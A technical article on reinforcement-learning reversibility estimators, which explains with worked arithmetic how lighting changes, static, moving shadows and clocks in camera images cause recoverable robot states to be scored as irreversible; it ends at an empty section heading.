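# How lighting, moving backgrounds, noise and clocks make image-based estimators report recoverable states as irreversible

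## Judging from observations whether an agent can go back

Reversibility estimation means working out whether an agent could get back to the state it was in before it acted. It comes up mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Outside a simulator, trial and error can do damage. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) give the examples of a car that crashes at speed and a robot that breaks the glasses it is learning to clean. Even harmless failures, they add, often stop the learning until a person puts everything back. An agent that could estimate well which actions it can undo could keep to those, or at least use the others sparingly.

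Robots usually have to judge from camera images whether they can go back, and images change for many reasons unrelated to damage, such as passing clouds, people walking by or flickering screens. A reversibility estimator is any procedure that scores how likely the agent is to be able to return to an earlier state. Irrelevant changes in the images can lead to spurious irreversibility, an error in which the estimator reports a state as lost although the agent could restore everything relevant in it and only irrelevant appearance has changed. Several quite different procedures count as reversibility estimators, and they go wrong in different ways.

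Take a robot that tidies a living room. The room has a vase on a low table, a window, a television that somebody left on and a clock on the wall. The robot is the agent. At each time step it picks an action, such as rolling forward or closing its gripper. The state is the full condition of the room at that moment: where the robot and the vase are, whether the vase is whole, how bright it is outside, what is on the television, what time it is. The robot doesn't receive the state. It receives an observation, in this case one camera frame, in which the vase and everything else in view arrive mixed together as pixels. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action, and a trajectory is the run of states or frames that results. (Most of the furniture comes from Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), who in *Learning the Arrow of Time* trained an estimator in a small grid world full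 of breakable vases, and then added random pixels, as a "noisy TV", and a clock.)

### Returning to the same state

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of an action a in a state s, within K steps, as

φ_K(s, a) = sup_π p_π( s ∈ τ(t+1 … t+K) | s_t = s, a_t = a ).

The agent takes action a in state s and then follows a policy π. The next K steps of its trajectory are τ(t+1 … t+K), and p_π is the probability that they include s. The "sup" gives the highest such probability over all policies. With no limit on the number of steps, this value is φ(s, a). An action is reversible when φ is 1 and irreversible when φ is 0. In a deterministic environment, φ is always 0 or 1. If the robot lifts the vase off the table and its gripper fails one time in ten while putting it back, φ is 0.9.

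Because of the "sup", the definition concerns what the agent could do, whatever it usually does. A robot that never puts cups back may still be able to. Recorded behaviour gives direct evidence only about a separate quantity, φ_π,K, which Grinsztajn and colleagues define for a fixed policy. Whether an action counts as irreversible also depends on K. In their example from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, a box pushed against a wall takes at least 17 moves to put back. That push counts as irreversible when K is 10 but not when K is 20.

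Most of the trouble, though, comes from the requirement that the agent return to the same state, s. Research on automated planning, where a program computes its actions from an explicit model of the world, has the same requirement. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026), a policy "strongly reverts" an action only if every possible outcome leads back to s and to no other final state. If s includes the reading on a wall clock, φ_K is 0 for everything the robot can do, even lifting a cup and setting it down again, because the clock won't show the same time for another twelve hours, which is longer than any sensible K. If s leaves out the clock, lifting the cup becomes reversible. The formula works with either description of the room, so someone has to choose what s includes.

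A looser requirement than an exact match is that the agent can return to any state in a set. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026), a suite of simulated robot tasks, counts a state as recoverable if the robot can get back to the range of conditions in which the task normally starts. Someone still has to decide which states belong in the set.

Changes in the room can be cosmetic, exogenous, both or neither. Cosmetic variation changes how a scene looks, such as its lighting or colour, but leaves the objects in it as they were. Exogenous variation evolves independently of the agent's actions, whether or not it matters. Evening light coming through the window is both. When the robot switches on a lamp, the change is cosmetic but not exogenous, and the robot can switch the lamp off again. A hailstone cracking the window pane is an exogenous change that isn't cosmetic, while the robot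 knocking over a vase is neither. The movement of the clock's hands is exogenous but not strictly cosmetic, since the hands really have moved, yet nobody needs the robot to undo it.

The endogenous state, or controllable state, is the part of the world whose evolution depends on the agent's actions, such as the robot's own position, the cups and the vase. Things outside it can still matter, as the cracked pane does to whoever lives there.

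### The return test

The most literal way to estimate reversibility is to act, wait, and check whether the earlier state comes back. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, do this by bookkeeping. After each action the program files a record with three entries: the state the agent was in, the action it took, and a deadline K steps ahead. On every later step it compares the current state with the open records. A match before the deadline closes the record with the label y = 1, and a missed deadline closes it with y = 0. The program then nudges its running score for that state and action:

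Φ ← (1 − α)Φ + αy.

With α at 0.01, the value in their comparison runs, one failure to return lowers a score of 0.80 to 0.792, and it takes 69 failures in a row to halve it. If the agent's behaviour stays steady, Φ settles at φ_π,K, the probability that the agent does return within K steps, so it measures how often the agent returns rather than whether it can.

Sorstkins and colleagues worked with two toy worlds, a grid of 48 squares beside a cliff and a taxi game with 500 states. In both, two states match only if they are the same entry in a table. But two camera frames almost never agree in every pixel, so a return test on images needs a distance and a tolerance. It counts frame x′ as a return to frame x when the distance between them is at most some ε. The program can measure that distance between raw pixels or between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from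 each frame.

Eysenbach and colleagues used a tolerance of this kind, though not on images. Their simulated robots earned a reward for returning to the start, and a reset counted as successful once the reward passed 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. In several tasks, the reward grew as the robot got closer to the start, a distance the program read directly from the simulator. They note that on a real robot, the program would have to infer from noisy sensors whether two states are the same.

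A learned measure of nearness can replace the distance. Rahaman and colleagues describe earlier work in which Savinov and others trained a network to predict whether two states lie within a certain number of random steps of each other. However, the prediction doesn't depend on the order of the states, so it is the same whether an object goes from whole to broken or from broken to whole.

A simulator also permits a much stronger test. Shaik and Venkataraman's "reset oracle" saves the complete simulated state, runs recovery routines to look for a way back, and then restores the saved state. They describe the resulting labels as a lower bound on irreversibility, but the labels seem to be an upper bound, since a search that misses a way back will label a recoverable state as irreversible. The labels are still far better than anything available on a real robot, which can't save and restore the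 state of the room.

### Which came first

Precedence estimators predict which of two observations came first, rather than whether the agent came back. The reasoning is that if two observations always occur in the same order, an irreversible step probably lies between them. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a glass and a rubber ball. A dropped glass is always whole before it is shattered. The ball falls and then "(approximately)" returns, so a frame of the ball up high is as likely to come after a frame of it on the floor as before. Calling this approximate return a return requires a decision about which states count as the same.

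Grinsztajn and colleagues write ψ(s, s′) for the probability that s′ comes after s, given that both occur in a trajectory. A value near 1 means that s′ nearly always comes later, and a value near 0.5 means that the order carries no information. To score an action they turn the pair around:

φ̄(s, a) = the average of ψ(s′, s) over the states s′ that a can lead to.

This is the chance of finding s after s′, so a low φ̄ points to an action that is hard to undo. (The direction is easy to lose. *Learning to Undo* restates ψ with its arguments swapped, and a training formula in the appendix of *There Is No Turning Back* fits the action score to ψ(s, s′). The second is presumably a slip, because the filter that uses the score rejects low values.)

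Training needs no human labels. The program picks two observations from a recorded trajectory, at most w time steps apart, and randomly swaps them half the time. A Siamese network, which applies the same weights to both inputs, turns each observation into an embedding. A second network takes the two embeddings side by side and outputs ψ(x, x′), the probability that the first observation, x, came before the second, x′. Whether the pair was swapped serves as the training label. The window w limits the gap because events far apart tend to be either trivial or impossible to put in order. Grinsztajn and colleagues used a window of 15 steps for Sokoban and the whole 120-step episode for Turf, a small grid world in which the agent turns grass brown by walking on it. The step from x to x′ counts as irreversible if ψ(x, x′) exceeds a threshold β.

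The definitions concern states s, but the network receives observations x. Any feature of the image that helps the network put two frames in order will help it lower its training error, even if that feature is unrelated to the vase.

Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that φ̄ is at least half of φ_π, so a very low score means that the agent, behaving as it did in the recordings, seldom gets back. To draw conclusions about whether the agent can get back, they assume that the policy takes every action with probability at least ρ. An action that is certainly reversible within K steps then scores at least ρ^K/2. One version of the Turf experiments used recordings of a random policy with four possible moves, so ρ was about 1/4, and an action that the agent can undo within two steps was guaranteed a score of only about 0.03. The filter in those experiments rejected everything under 0.2. It may have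 worked well at that threshold, but the theorem doesn't rule out that harmless actions score below it.

A simpler problem is that the classifier can mistake a habit for a constraint. If the robot always dusts the shelf before it waters the plants, the classifier will learn that order with great confidence, even though the robot could do the tasks in either order. To avoid this, Grinsztajn and colleagues rely on policies that keep changing during training and stay partly random. In other cases, the order of frames carries no information. Shaik and Venkataraman point out that once an object has come to rest on the floor, out of reach, successive frames are identical. The classifier then can't distinguish a permanent loss from a period when nothing happens to be moving.

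### A quantity that rises with time

Rahaman and colleagues give each state a single number, h(s), which they train to go up as time passes. They call it the h-potential. The objective is the average rise from one state to the next,

J[h] = average of h(s′) − h(s), where s′ directly follows s,

and training maximises J[h] + λT[h]. Without the second term h could grow without limit. The regulariser T can take several forms, and the most instructive is minus the average of (h(s′) − h(s))², which penalises every change in h, up or down.

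A small calculation shows why the two terms together identify one-way steps. Suppose a share p of the crossings between states A and B go from A to B and the rest go back, and let Δ = h(B) − h(A). Averaged over those crossings, the objective is (2p − 1)Δ − λΔ², which is largest at Δ = (2p − 1)/(2λ). Vases only go from whole to broken, so p = 1 and h rises by 1/(2λ). If the robot rolls from left to right as often as from right to left, p = 1/2 and h does not change. At p = 3/4, h rises by half as much as it does for the vase.

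A random policy first produces a few thousand trajectories (in the vase world, 4,096 trajectories of 128 steps each). The program then repeatedly draws two adjacent states, computes the rise in h and adjusts a neural network to increase it, subject to the regulariser. The policy has to be unskilled, because a robot that was good at mending pottery would produce recordings in which vases go from broken to whole, and h would then rise with every repair.

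The score for a step is the difference η = h(s′) − h(s). These differences add up along a trajectory, so breaking a hundred vases should score about a hundred times as much as breaking one. A precedence probability can't grow this way because it can't exceed 1. But η has no natural scale, and in one experiment Rahaman and colleagues set their alarm threshold at 5,000. They also warn that η = 0 proves little, because two states that no trajectory connects can have the same h.

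### Practising the way back

Eysenbach and colleagues train an agent with two policies, a forward policy that attempts the task and a reset policy that is rewarded for returning to the starting conditions. The agent also learns a value function, Q_reset(s, a), which estimates the total reward the reset policy will collect if the agent takes action a in state s. If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, Q_reset estimates the probability that the reset will succeed.

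Before each step, the agent checks Q_reset for the action that the forward policy proposes. If the value is below a limit Q_min, the agent doesn't take the action, and the reset policy takes over. Value estimates for unfamiliar states are unreliable, so in most of the experiments the agent trained 20 value functions and used the lowest estimate. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, the agent requests a manual reset.

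This approach comes closest to the "sup" in the definition because it scores a policy meant to return. It underestimates the chance of returning at first, when the reset policy is still poor, and the set of permitted states grows as the policy improves. Shaik and Venkataraman use a current version of the same idea. Their Q_rev estimates the discounted probability of getting back, so longer returns count for less. When it falls below a threshold τ, the program switches to the action with the highest Q_rev. They set τ using labels from the simulator.

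The reward must still specify when the robot has succeeded in returning, so someone has to decide which states count as the same. This is easy with access to the simulator, but with only a camera it requires the same return test as before, judged from images.

Images may still contain the information needed to judge whether a state is recoverable. Shaik and Venkataraman gave camera frames to Qwen2-VL, a model trained on images and text. When they asked it directly whether a state was recoverable, it scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A linear classifier on the model's internal features scored above 0.95. But that classifier learned from the simulator's labels, and such detectors did not transfer to manipulation tasks with a different structure.

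### What a false alarm costs

An agent can use a reversibility score as a penalty or as a filter. Grinsztajn and colleagues built one algorithm of each kind on their precedence estimator.

Reversibility-Aware Exploration (RAE) subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the estimator flags a step. In Turf, the penalty was 0.1 × ψ for each step with ψ above 0.8 and zero otherwise, so the agent could still walk on the grass if the goal's reward outweighed the penalty. Rahaman and colleagues subtract a multiple of η whenever η is positive, and Sorstkins and colleagues subtract λ(1 − Φ), which penalizes every action with a score below 1.

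Reversibility-Aware Control (RAC) rejects actions outright. The policy proposes an action, the program estimates its reversibility, and if the estimate lies below β the program draws again until something passes. This requires a score before the robot has moved, so a separate network learns to predict the precedence score from the current observation and the proposed action. The early abort of Eysenbach and colleagues is a filter too, with the difference that a rejected action hands control to the reset policy. (The letter β works in opposite directions here. In RAE it is a ceiling on precedence, and lowering it produces more alarms. In RAC it is a floor on reversibility, and raising it does.)

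Either way, a false alarm does some harm. In a pole-balancing task where the penalty was the only reward, Grinsztajn and colleagues noticed that too low a ceiling could teach the agent to end the episode as soon as possible, since every further step risked another penalty. In Turf, a floor above 0.4 kept the agent from reaching the goal at all. Eysenbach and colleagues found that their more cautious agents stopped exploring a grid world when Q_min was too high. When Sorstkins and colleagues added only the reversibility penalty, their agent fell off the cliff 2.38 times per episode, slightly more than an ordinary learner's 2.21.

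Alarms that cover every action at once are worse. A penalty that falls equally on all actions no longer steers the agent towards the safer ones, and mostly rewards it for finishing early. RAC's rule fails in this case because it divides by the total probability of the actions that pass. If none pass, that total is zero and the program keeps sampling actions forever. Adjusting the threshold β helps only if the scores rank actions correctly. If rolling across the carpet in fading light scores as less reversible than breaking the vase, any threshold that stops the robot from breaking the vase will also stop it from crossing the room.

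## Why changes outside the agent's control make recoverable states look lost

Suppose the robot lifts a cup, dusts underneath and puts the cup back exactly where it was. By then the clock has advanced, the light has changed and the television shows a different picture. Whether an estimator counts the cup as restored depends on how it compares frames and on how the rest of the room changes. Simple arithmetic is enough to distinguish the combinations that make every action look irreversible from those that are harmless.

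### Two parts of an observation

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, introduced a formal model for scenes like this, the exogenous block Markov decision process, or Ex-BMDP. Their example is an agent walking past a pond in a park. Its position on the path is the endogenous state, while the ducks, the ripples and the sunlight make up the exogenous part. Call the endogenous state s and the exogenous part e. When the agent takes action a, the two change separately:

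P(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(e′ | e).

The action appears only in the first factor. The model also assumes that each observation x contains enough information to work out both s and e. So x can come back only if s and e come back at the same moment, and for any action

φ_K(x, a) ≤ φ_K(s, a).

The best chance of restoring the whole observation within K steps can be much lower than the best chance of restoring the part the agent controls. An estimator that treats the frame as the state can estimate the first chance correctly and still greatly underestimate the second.

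The size of the gap depends on how e changes over time. Independent noise takes a fresh random value at every step, like static on a television. Drift goes one way, like fading evening light. A cycle repeats after a fixed number of steps, like a ceiling fan or daylight over several days. A symmetric random walk takes small steps up or down with equal probability, which is roughly what passing clouds do to the brightness of a room. (A wall clock is strictly a cycle, but in any recording shorter than twelve hours it behaves as drift.)

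### Waiting for an exact match

Start with independent noise that is equally likely to take any of M values, and suppose the agent gets back to s on m separate occasions before the deadline. On each occasion e has a chance of 1/M of matching, so the chance of at least one full match is

1 − (1 − 1/M)^m.

A single 8-bit pixel of static has 256 possible values. With 50 visits to s, the chance of a match is about 0.18. A second random pixel raises M to 65,536 and cuts the chance to 0.0008. For an even chance of a match, the agent would have to return about 177 times with one random pixel, 45,000 times with two and 11.6 million times with three. A return test that keeps records of this kind would therefore give a score of 0.18 or less to a robot that put the cup back all 50 times.

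The noise also leaves less data for each table entry. One random pixel would turn the 500 states of the taxi game from *Learning to Undo* into 128,000 entries, and the agent would visit each one 256 times less often.

A clock that only counts upwards never repeats a value, so the chance of a match is zero for every action and every K. If the clock repeats every P steps, the chance is still zero when P is greater than K. When P is K or less, the agent must be back in s at exactly the step when the clock repeats, which is easy if it can wait there but can be harder if it can't. For example, on a grid where every action moves the agent one square, each round trip takes an even number of steps, so if P is odd, the first possible match comes only after 2P steps.

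Random walks fall in between. If e moves up or down by one unit per step, it has a chance of about 1/√(πn) of being back at its starting value after 2n steps, or 0.11 after 50 steps. A robot that undoes its action within two steps and then waits has a better chance, about 0.89, of seeing the starting value at least once in those 50 steps. With three independent values that each move this way, the chance that all three return to their starting values at the same time is only about 0.28, however long the robot waits.

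An agent that practises returning to earlier states has the same problem if its reward for a successful return depends on matching images. Florensa, Degrave and colleagues (2019) note in *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* that for high-dimensional images, the probability of ever earning such a reward is negligible. They get around this by relabelling, which means treating a frame the agent reached up to 32 steps later as its original goal during training. This guarantees some successes at reaching later frames, but reversibility depends on reaching earlier ones. With a clock in view, no recording shows the agent returning to an earlier frame. The value of the reset policy is then zero for every action, and an agent that checks this value against a minimum never gets to do its task. If the images do repeat, but only after a long cycle, discounting makes the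 value almost as low. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a match that takes 500 steps to recur is worth at most 0.0066.

### Pixel distance

A tolerance removes the need for an exact match, but irrelevant changes can still be larger than relevant ones. For example, a greyscale image of 84 × 84 pixels has 7,056 values, each from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The squared distance between two such frames is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels.

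- If a 5 × 5 object moves to another spot, 25 pixels change where it was and 25 where it is now. Each changes by at most 1, so the squared distance is at most 50.
- If nothing moves but the whole image brightens by 0.1, every pixel adds 0.01, which comes to about 70.6.
- If nothing changes except a 20 × 20 television screen showing static, each of its 400 pixels adds 1/6 on average, which is the mean squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The total is about 66.7.

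So a frame with the cup back in its place and the room slightly brighter is further from the original than a frame with the cup somewhere else. Any tolerance loose enough to accept the first will also accept the second. The figure of 50 is a best case, since it assumes a white object on a black background. For a cup that differs from its surroundings by 0.3, it falls to 4.5, which a brightness shift of 0.025 is enough to match. Doubling the camera's resolution doesn't help, because it multiplies the contributions of both the cup and the light by four.

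Static causes fewer problems than changing light because the screen's contribution of 66.7 hardly varies from one pair of frames to the next (its standard deviation is about 3.9). If the television is always on, frames with the white object back in place will score around 67 and frames with it displaced around 117, so a tolerance of 90 separates them almost perfectly. Static is a serious problem only for the low-contrast cup, whose 4.5 is about as large as the random fluctuation. A lighting shift of 0.1 adds 70.6, a shift of 0.2 adds 282, and no shift adds nothing, so no single tolerance suits all three.

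Even without distractors, pixel distance can be a poor measure of how close a state is to the goal. Florensa and colleagues tracked it as a simulated ball moved around a wall to the position shown in a goal image. The distance stayed at the same noisy level until the ball was close to the goal, and it never fell to zero afterwards because the frames never matched exactly. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) gives the general reason, which is that similar arrangements of the world can look extremely different as images. However, *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) reports that pixel distance worked reasonably well for arranging a simulated rope of pearls, where the images were clean and the background fixed, but did not work with real images of unfamiliar objects.

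### Why embeddings can inherit the problem

The usual response is to compare embeddings instead of pixels, in the hope that a trained network discards irrelevant details. Whether it does depends on what the network learned to do.

An autoencoder learns to squeeze an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. Its training error is typically the squared pixel distance, so the arithmetic above carries over. If the embedding has room for only the brightness or the cup's position, storing the brightness reduces the error by 70.6 units, and storing the position reduces it by at most 50. In the rope experiment, distances between autoencoder embeddings did no better than pixel distances. *Comparing Reconstruction- and Contrastive-based Models for Visual Task Planning* (2021) found that purely reconstruction-based models tend to fail when irrelevant factors vary, in a box-moving task with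 changing viewpoints and a shelf-arranging task with extra objects. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) found that reconstruction becomes less suitable for perception tasks as the background gets more complicated.

Other networks predict the embedding of a later frame from that of an earlier one, without reconstructing the image. They are trained partly to pick the true later frame from a set of candidates, and in the standard version the wrong candidates come from other recordings. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, show that a network can then pick correctly without representing anything that moves. It can identify the true frame by the dust on the lens, which stays the same throughout a recording but differs between recordings.

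They tested this on simulated videos of a wandering dot and real videos of a swinging pendulum, with added noise whose persistence they could adjust. When the noise changed at every frame, the embeddings remained about as informative as those of a network trained directly on the right answers. When it stayed fixed within each recording, the error in reading off the dot's position or the pendulum's angle rose towards the level of random guessing as the noise got stronger. More recordings and longer ones did not help. (They were building on *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), which first reported the failure with fixed noise.)

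In a two-dimensional version of the pendulum embedding, frames without noise formed a ring that followed the pendulum's angle. With fixed noise, the ring broke into clusters specific to particular recordings, though the frames within a cluster still traced an arc as the pendulum moved. This suggests that a return test might still work if it compares two frames from the same recording. It probably wouldn't work if it compares today's room with a photograph of the tidy room from yesterday, because the change in light between the two days would outweigh any other difference.

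Gulati and Nemenman's remedy is to take the wrong candidates from the same recording as the right one. The dust is identical in all of them, so it can't help identify the right frame. This worked on both datasets, but it would encourage a network to encode a clock, because within one recording the clock reading identifies the right frame perfectly. The standard line-up compares frames from the same time step of different recordings. If every recording starts its clock at zero, all the candidates show the same time, so the clock can't help identify the right frame.

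Long-range prediction also filters out some distractors but not others. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, plan by minimising the distance between a predicted embedding and the embedding of a goal image. They use several layers of embeddings, with higher layers predicting further ahead. In one of their simulated worlds, a distractor drifts smoothly and occasionally jumps to a random place. The higher layers keep the agent's position but mostly lose the distractor's, which can't be predicted far ahead. This kind of training favours whatever the network can predict, so it gives the network no reason to drop a clock, which is predictable at any range.

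Embeddings can go wrong even when they consist of discrete labels. Efroni and colleagues analyse an earlier algorithm, HOMER, which learns its labels by distinguishing real transitions from fake ones. In the park, it can distinguish two walks between the same two points if the ducks behaved differently, so it can assign a separate label to every combination of position and duck arrangement. Efroni and colleagues call this under-abstraction. A return test on those labels is again an exact match, with M equal to the number of duck arrangements.

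### What the order of frames gives away

Precedence estimators don't care how far apart two frames are. For them, a change in the room matters only if it reveals which frame came first. As long as the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on e, the two parts of the observation contribute separate evidence, which multiplies. For two frames x = (s, e) and x′ = (s′, e′) a fixed number of steps apart, the ideal classifier's odds are

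ψ(x, x′) / (1 − ψ(x, x′)) = R_s · R_e.

R_s is how often s comes before s′ in the recordings, divided by how often s′ comes before s, and R_e is the same ratio for the exogenous part.

Two independent draws of static are equally likely in either order, so R_e is 1 and the static has no effect on the estimate. This holds on average, but a large network can memorise the order of the static bursts in a small set of recordings, and it will then do well on those recordings and badly on new ones. A clock reading of 10:05 never comes before one of 10:04, so for a clock R_e is infinite and ψ is 1 for every pair of frames, whatever happened to the cup.

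Slow drift in lighting is enough to make recoverable states look lost. Suppose the light fades steadily by 0.1 over an episode of 120 steps, and each pixel has independent camera noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The noise in the average over 7,056 pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.00024, while the light falls by 0.00083 per step. A classifier that only compares average brightness will therefore put two neighbouring frames in the right order about 99% of the time. The same fading adds about 0.005 to the squared pixel distance between those frames, which is too little to affect any return test.

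Physicists have used classifiers of this sort to study irreversibility itself. Seif, Hafezi and Jarzynski (2019), in *Machine learning the thermodynamic arrow of time*, trained one to tell whether the recorded trajectory of a physical system was running forwards or backwards, and its performance matched the limits set by statistical mechanics. *Machine learning the arrow of time in solid-state spins* (2026) checked where the signal came from by retraining its network on simulated trajectories without the measurements that make the process irreversible, and got a sharply different result. A good time-order classifier therefore detects real irreversibility in whatever it observes, but in the living room, most of that irreversibility may come from the clock.

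The h-potential fares no better in theory. With the regulariser that penalises squared changes, the best possible rise in h on any step is 1/(2λ). Ordinarily h can't rise that much on every step, because the robot keeps returning to earlier states and the rises and falls over a round trip have to cancel. With a clock in the observation there are no round trips. Setting h to the clock reading divided by 2λ gives every step the best possible rise, and breaking the vase then scores exactly the same as rolling across the carpet. (In practice, the clock that Rahaman and colleagues added to their vase world mostly raised the score of every step by a constant. They used a different regulariser and a network that need not have reached the optimum.)

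A regulariser that penalises the size of h itself produces the opposite mistake. Rahaman and colleagues show that, under this penalty, the best h for any state is proportional to the probability that a recording ends there minus the probability that it starts there. With a clock in the image, observations from the middle of a recording never come first or last, so they all get h = 0, even if a vase breaks halfway through.

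### When every action scores as irreversible

When a clock is in view, the precedence score φ̄ is zero for every action the robot can take. Reversibility-Aware Control therefore rejects them all, including standing still, so its normalising constant Z, the total probability of the accepted actions, is zero.

Reversibility-Aware Exploration keeps running but penalizes every step. In Turf, the penalty would be 0.1 per step, or 12 over a full 120-step episode, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Grass and stone now carry the same penalty, so the agent does best to take the shortest route. If that route crosses the grass, the safety penalty will lead the agent to walk on it.

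This is consistent with the theorem of Grinsztajn and colleagues that φ̄ is at least half of φ_π, the chance that the agent does return under its usual behaviour. Their proof treats recurrent states, which the agent keeps returning to, separately from transient states, which it may leave for good. A frame with a clock in it occurs only once, so it is transient, its chance of returning is zero, and the theorem reduces to 0 ≥ 0. If the clock is covered and the robot rolls back and forth for ever, every position is recurrent, φ_π is 1, and the proof shows that φ̄ tends to 1/2 as the recordings get longer. The robot moves the same way in both cases, and only the definition of the state differs.

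The estimator's value of φ̄ = 0 is statistically correct, because the observation never recurs. The mistake is treating the whole frame as the state. More data and a better classifier can't fix the score and will usually make it worse, because a well-trained classifier will detect a small clock in the corner of the image that a poorly trained one might miss.

### Random walks and cycles of light

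Suppose passing clouds make the whole image randomly brighter or darker by 0.01 at each step. After n steps, the average squared distance due to light alone is about 0.7n, so after 71 steps it equals the 50 units caused by the moved object. A return test is therefore more likely to report an object as lost the longer the robot takes to put it back.

The same clouds give no information about the order of frames if the brightness stays within limits and recordings start at a typical moment. A rise from 0.50 to 0.51 is then as common as a fall from 0.51 to 0.50, so R_e is 1. But if every recording begins at the same brightness, for instance because somebody resets the lighting, a frame far from that value probably comes late, so the random walk gives some information about order.

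Cyclic changes can cause false alarms in some estimators but not others. Suppose the brightness follows a smooth wave that deviates from its average by up to 0.1 and repeats every 40 steps. Each recording starts at a random point in the wave. Frames half a cycle apart then differ by an average of 141 units of squared distance, nearly three times as much as the moved object can account for. A return test with a deadline of 20 steps will raise many false alarms, but a precedence classifier given only the brightness will raise none, because a wave of this shape looks the same when the recording runs backwards.

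That changes if the frame also shows which part of the cycle it belongs to, as moving shadows do. The classifier can then learn that one position of the shadows comes just before the next, with a confidence that depends on the training window w. The 15-step window from the Sokoban experiments was meant as a safeguard, but it is too short for the shadows to come round again. Each position therefore always comes before the next, and ψ is 1 for every step the robot takes, which makes a harmless cycle look irreversible. With a window that covers a whole episode of 120 steps, many training pairs show the shadows going most of the way round, from the later position back to the earlier one. Judging by the shadows alone, ψ for neighbouring positions is then 0.66, which is below the ceiling of 0.8 used in Turf, so the alarm stops.

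The h-potential avoids this particular problem because h is a single number for each state, so it can't keep rising all the way round a loop. Rahaman and colleagues prove that if a process starts in equilibrium, meaning that the probabilities of its states don't change from one step to the next, the best h is zero everywhere. A cycle with a random starting phase meets that condition. Similarly, the learned h was nearly constant in their simulation of a car rocking in a frictionless valley. Pairwise order, however, can form a loop. Grinsztajn and colleagues give an example with three states in a ring, in which the first tends to precede the second, the second the third, and the third the first.

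Both estimators lose their protection if all recordings start at the same phase of the cycle. A robot that works from eight to noon every day records shadows getting shorter but never longer, so the daylight cycle looks the same as one-way drift in its recordings.

The table shows how each family responds when the robot has restored everything it controls. The last row applies to a reset policy that is rewarded for matching images exactly.

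| Estimator | Independent noise | Drift or clock | Cycle | Symmetric random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Almost no matches with two or more random pixels | No matches, so every action scores 0 | No matches if the cycle is longer than K | Matches are rarer with more independent values |
| Pixel distance | Nearly constant addition; a looser tolerance can absorb it | False alarms increase with time away | False alarms unless the return comes at a similar phase | False alarms increase with time away |
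| Embedding distance | Prediction tends to discard it; reconstruction may keep it | Depends on training; prediction can favour it | May persist if predictable | Depends on how slowly it changes |
| Precedence | No effect on average | Every step looks irreversible | No effect if only a symmetric change in brightness is visible; otherwise false alarms with a short window | No effect from a typical start |
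| h-potential | No effect on average | Equal rise at every step with the squared-change penalty | No effect with a random starting phase | No effect from a typical start |
| Value of a reset policy | Close to 0 | 0 for every action | Small if the cycle is long | Lower with more independent values |

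## Experiments that added noise and clocks to reversibility estimators

Rahaman and colleagues tested two of these cases. They trained the h-potential in a small world full of vases, then again with random pixels added to the observation, and again with a clock. The random pixels did little harm, as the theory predicts. The clock raised the score of every step, though most of the vase breakages still stood out.

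### Random pixels and a clock in the vase world

The world is a grid of 7 × 7 cells. At the start of each episode every cell has an even chance of holding a vase, and an agent that enters a cell with a vase destroys it. The program receives three 7 × 7 grids of zeros and ones instead of a camera image. These grids mark the positions of the agent, the vases and the goal, and a neural network with two layers of 256 units turns them into h. The regulariser in this experiment was weight decay, which penalises large weights in the network, rather than a penalty on changes in h. Training stopped after 10,000 batches of 128 steps, or about 2.4 passes through the recordings.

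Without any distractor, h stayed level while the agent moved around, but it jumped by roughly the same amount whenever a vase broke, so it effectively tracked the number of broken vases.

For the noisy TV, Rahaman and colleagues added a fourth 7 × 7 grid and filled it with new random values at every step. For the clock, they set every pixel in the fourth grid to t/128 at step t, so the grid brightened steadily from 0 to 1 over a recording. With random pixels, the signal between breakages became noisier, but the spikes remained clearly visible. With the clock, they report that h "latches on to the clock signal", which added a constant to its rise at every step. The spikes were still visible "for the most part". They concluded that the method is fairly robust to uncorrelated noise but that a signal correlated with time might interfere with it.

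A simplified version of the network accounts for both results. In this version, h is a weighted sum of the inputs, and weight decay is the only regulariser. The rises in h along a recording add up to h's final value minus its first value, so the best weight for each input is proportional to that input's average change from the start to the end of a recording.

- A clock pixel goes from 0 to about 1 in every recording, so its weight is 1 (in arbitrary units). Each of the 49 clock pixels rises by 1/128 per step, which adds 49/128, or about 0.38, to the score of every step.
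- A cell starts with a vase in half the recordings. If the agent visits that cell in, say, 60% of them, the vase input falls by 0.3 on average and gets a weight of −0.3. Breaking that vase then adds 0.3 to the score.
- A random pixel has no average change, apart from sampling error. With 4,096 recordings, its weight comes out at about 0.006 in either direction. Together the 49 random pixels make the score jitter by about 0.02 per step, far less than the 0.3 from a vase.

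So the random pixels produce a slightly noisy background, and the clock produces a raised floor with the vase spikes on top. (The real network isn't linear, which may be why some of its spikes were harder to see.)

The same arithmetic suggests that the clock's size matters. A clock that occupied one pixel instead of 49 would add only 0.008 to each step, which is negligible. An h-potential with weight decay might therefore work with a small wall clock in view but fail under evening light that changes the whole frame. This would be an advantage over a precedence classifier, since one legible clock in the corner of the image is enough to mislead it. The advantage would disappear with the squared-change penalty, whose best solution depends only on whether the clock is readable.

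Rahaman and colleagues plot both results as η along sampled trajectories, with dashed lines where vases break. The plots don't show the rate of false alarms or missed breakages at any threshold, or how much the results vary between training runs. The phrase "for the most part" implies that the clock obscured some breakages, but the 2019 paper doesn't report how many.

### The safety penalty with a clock in view

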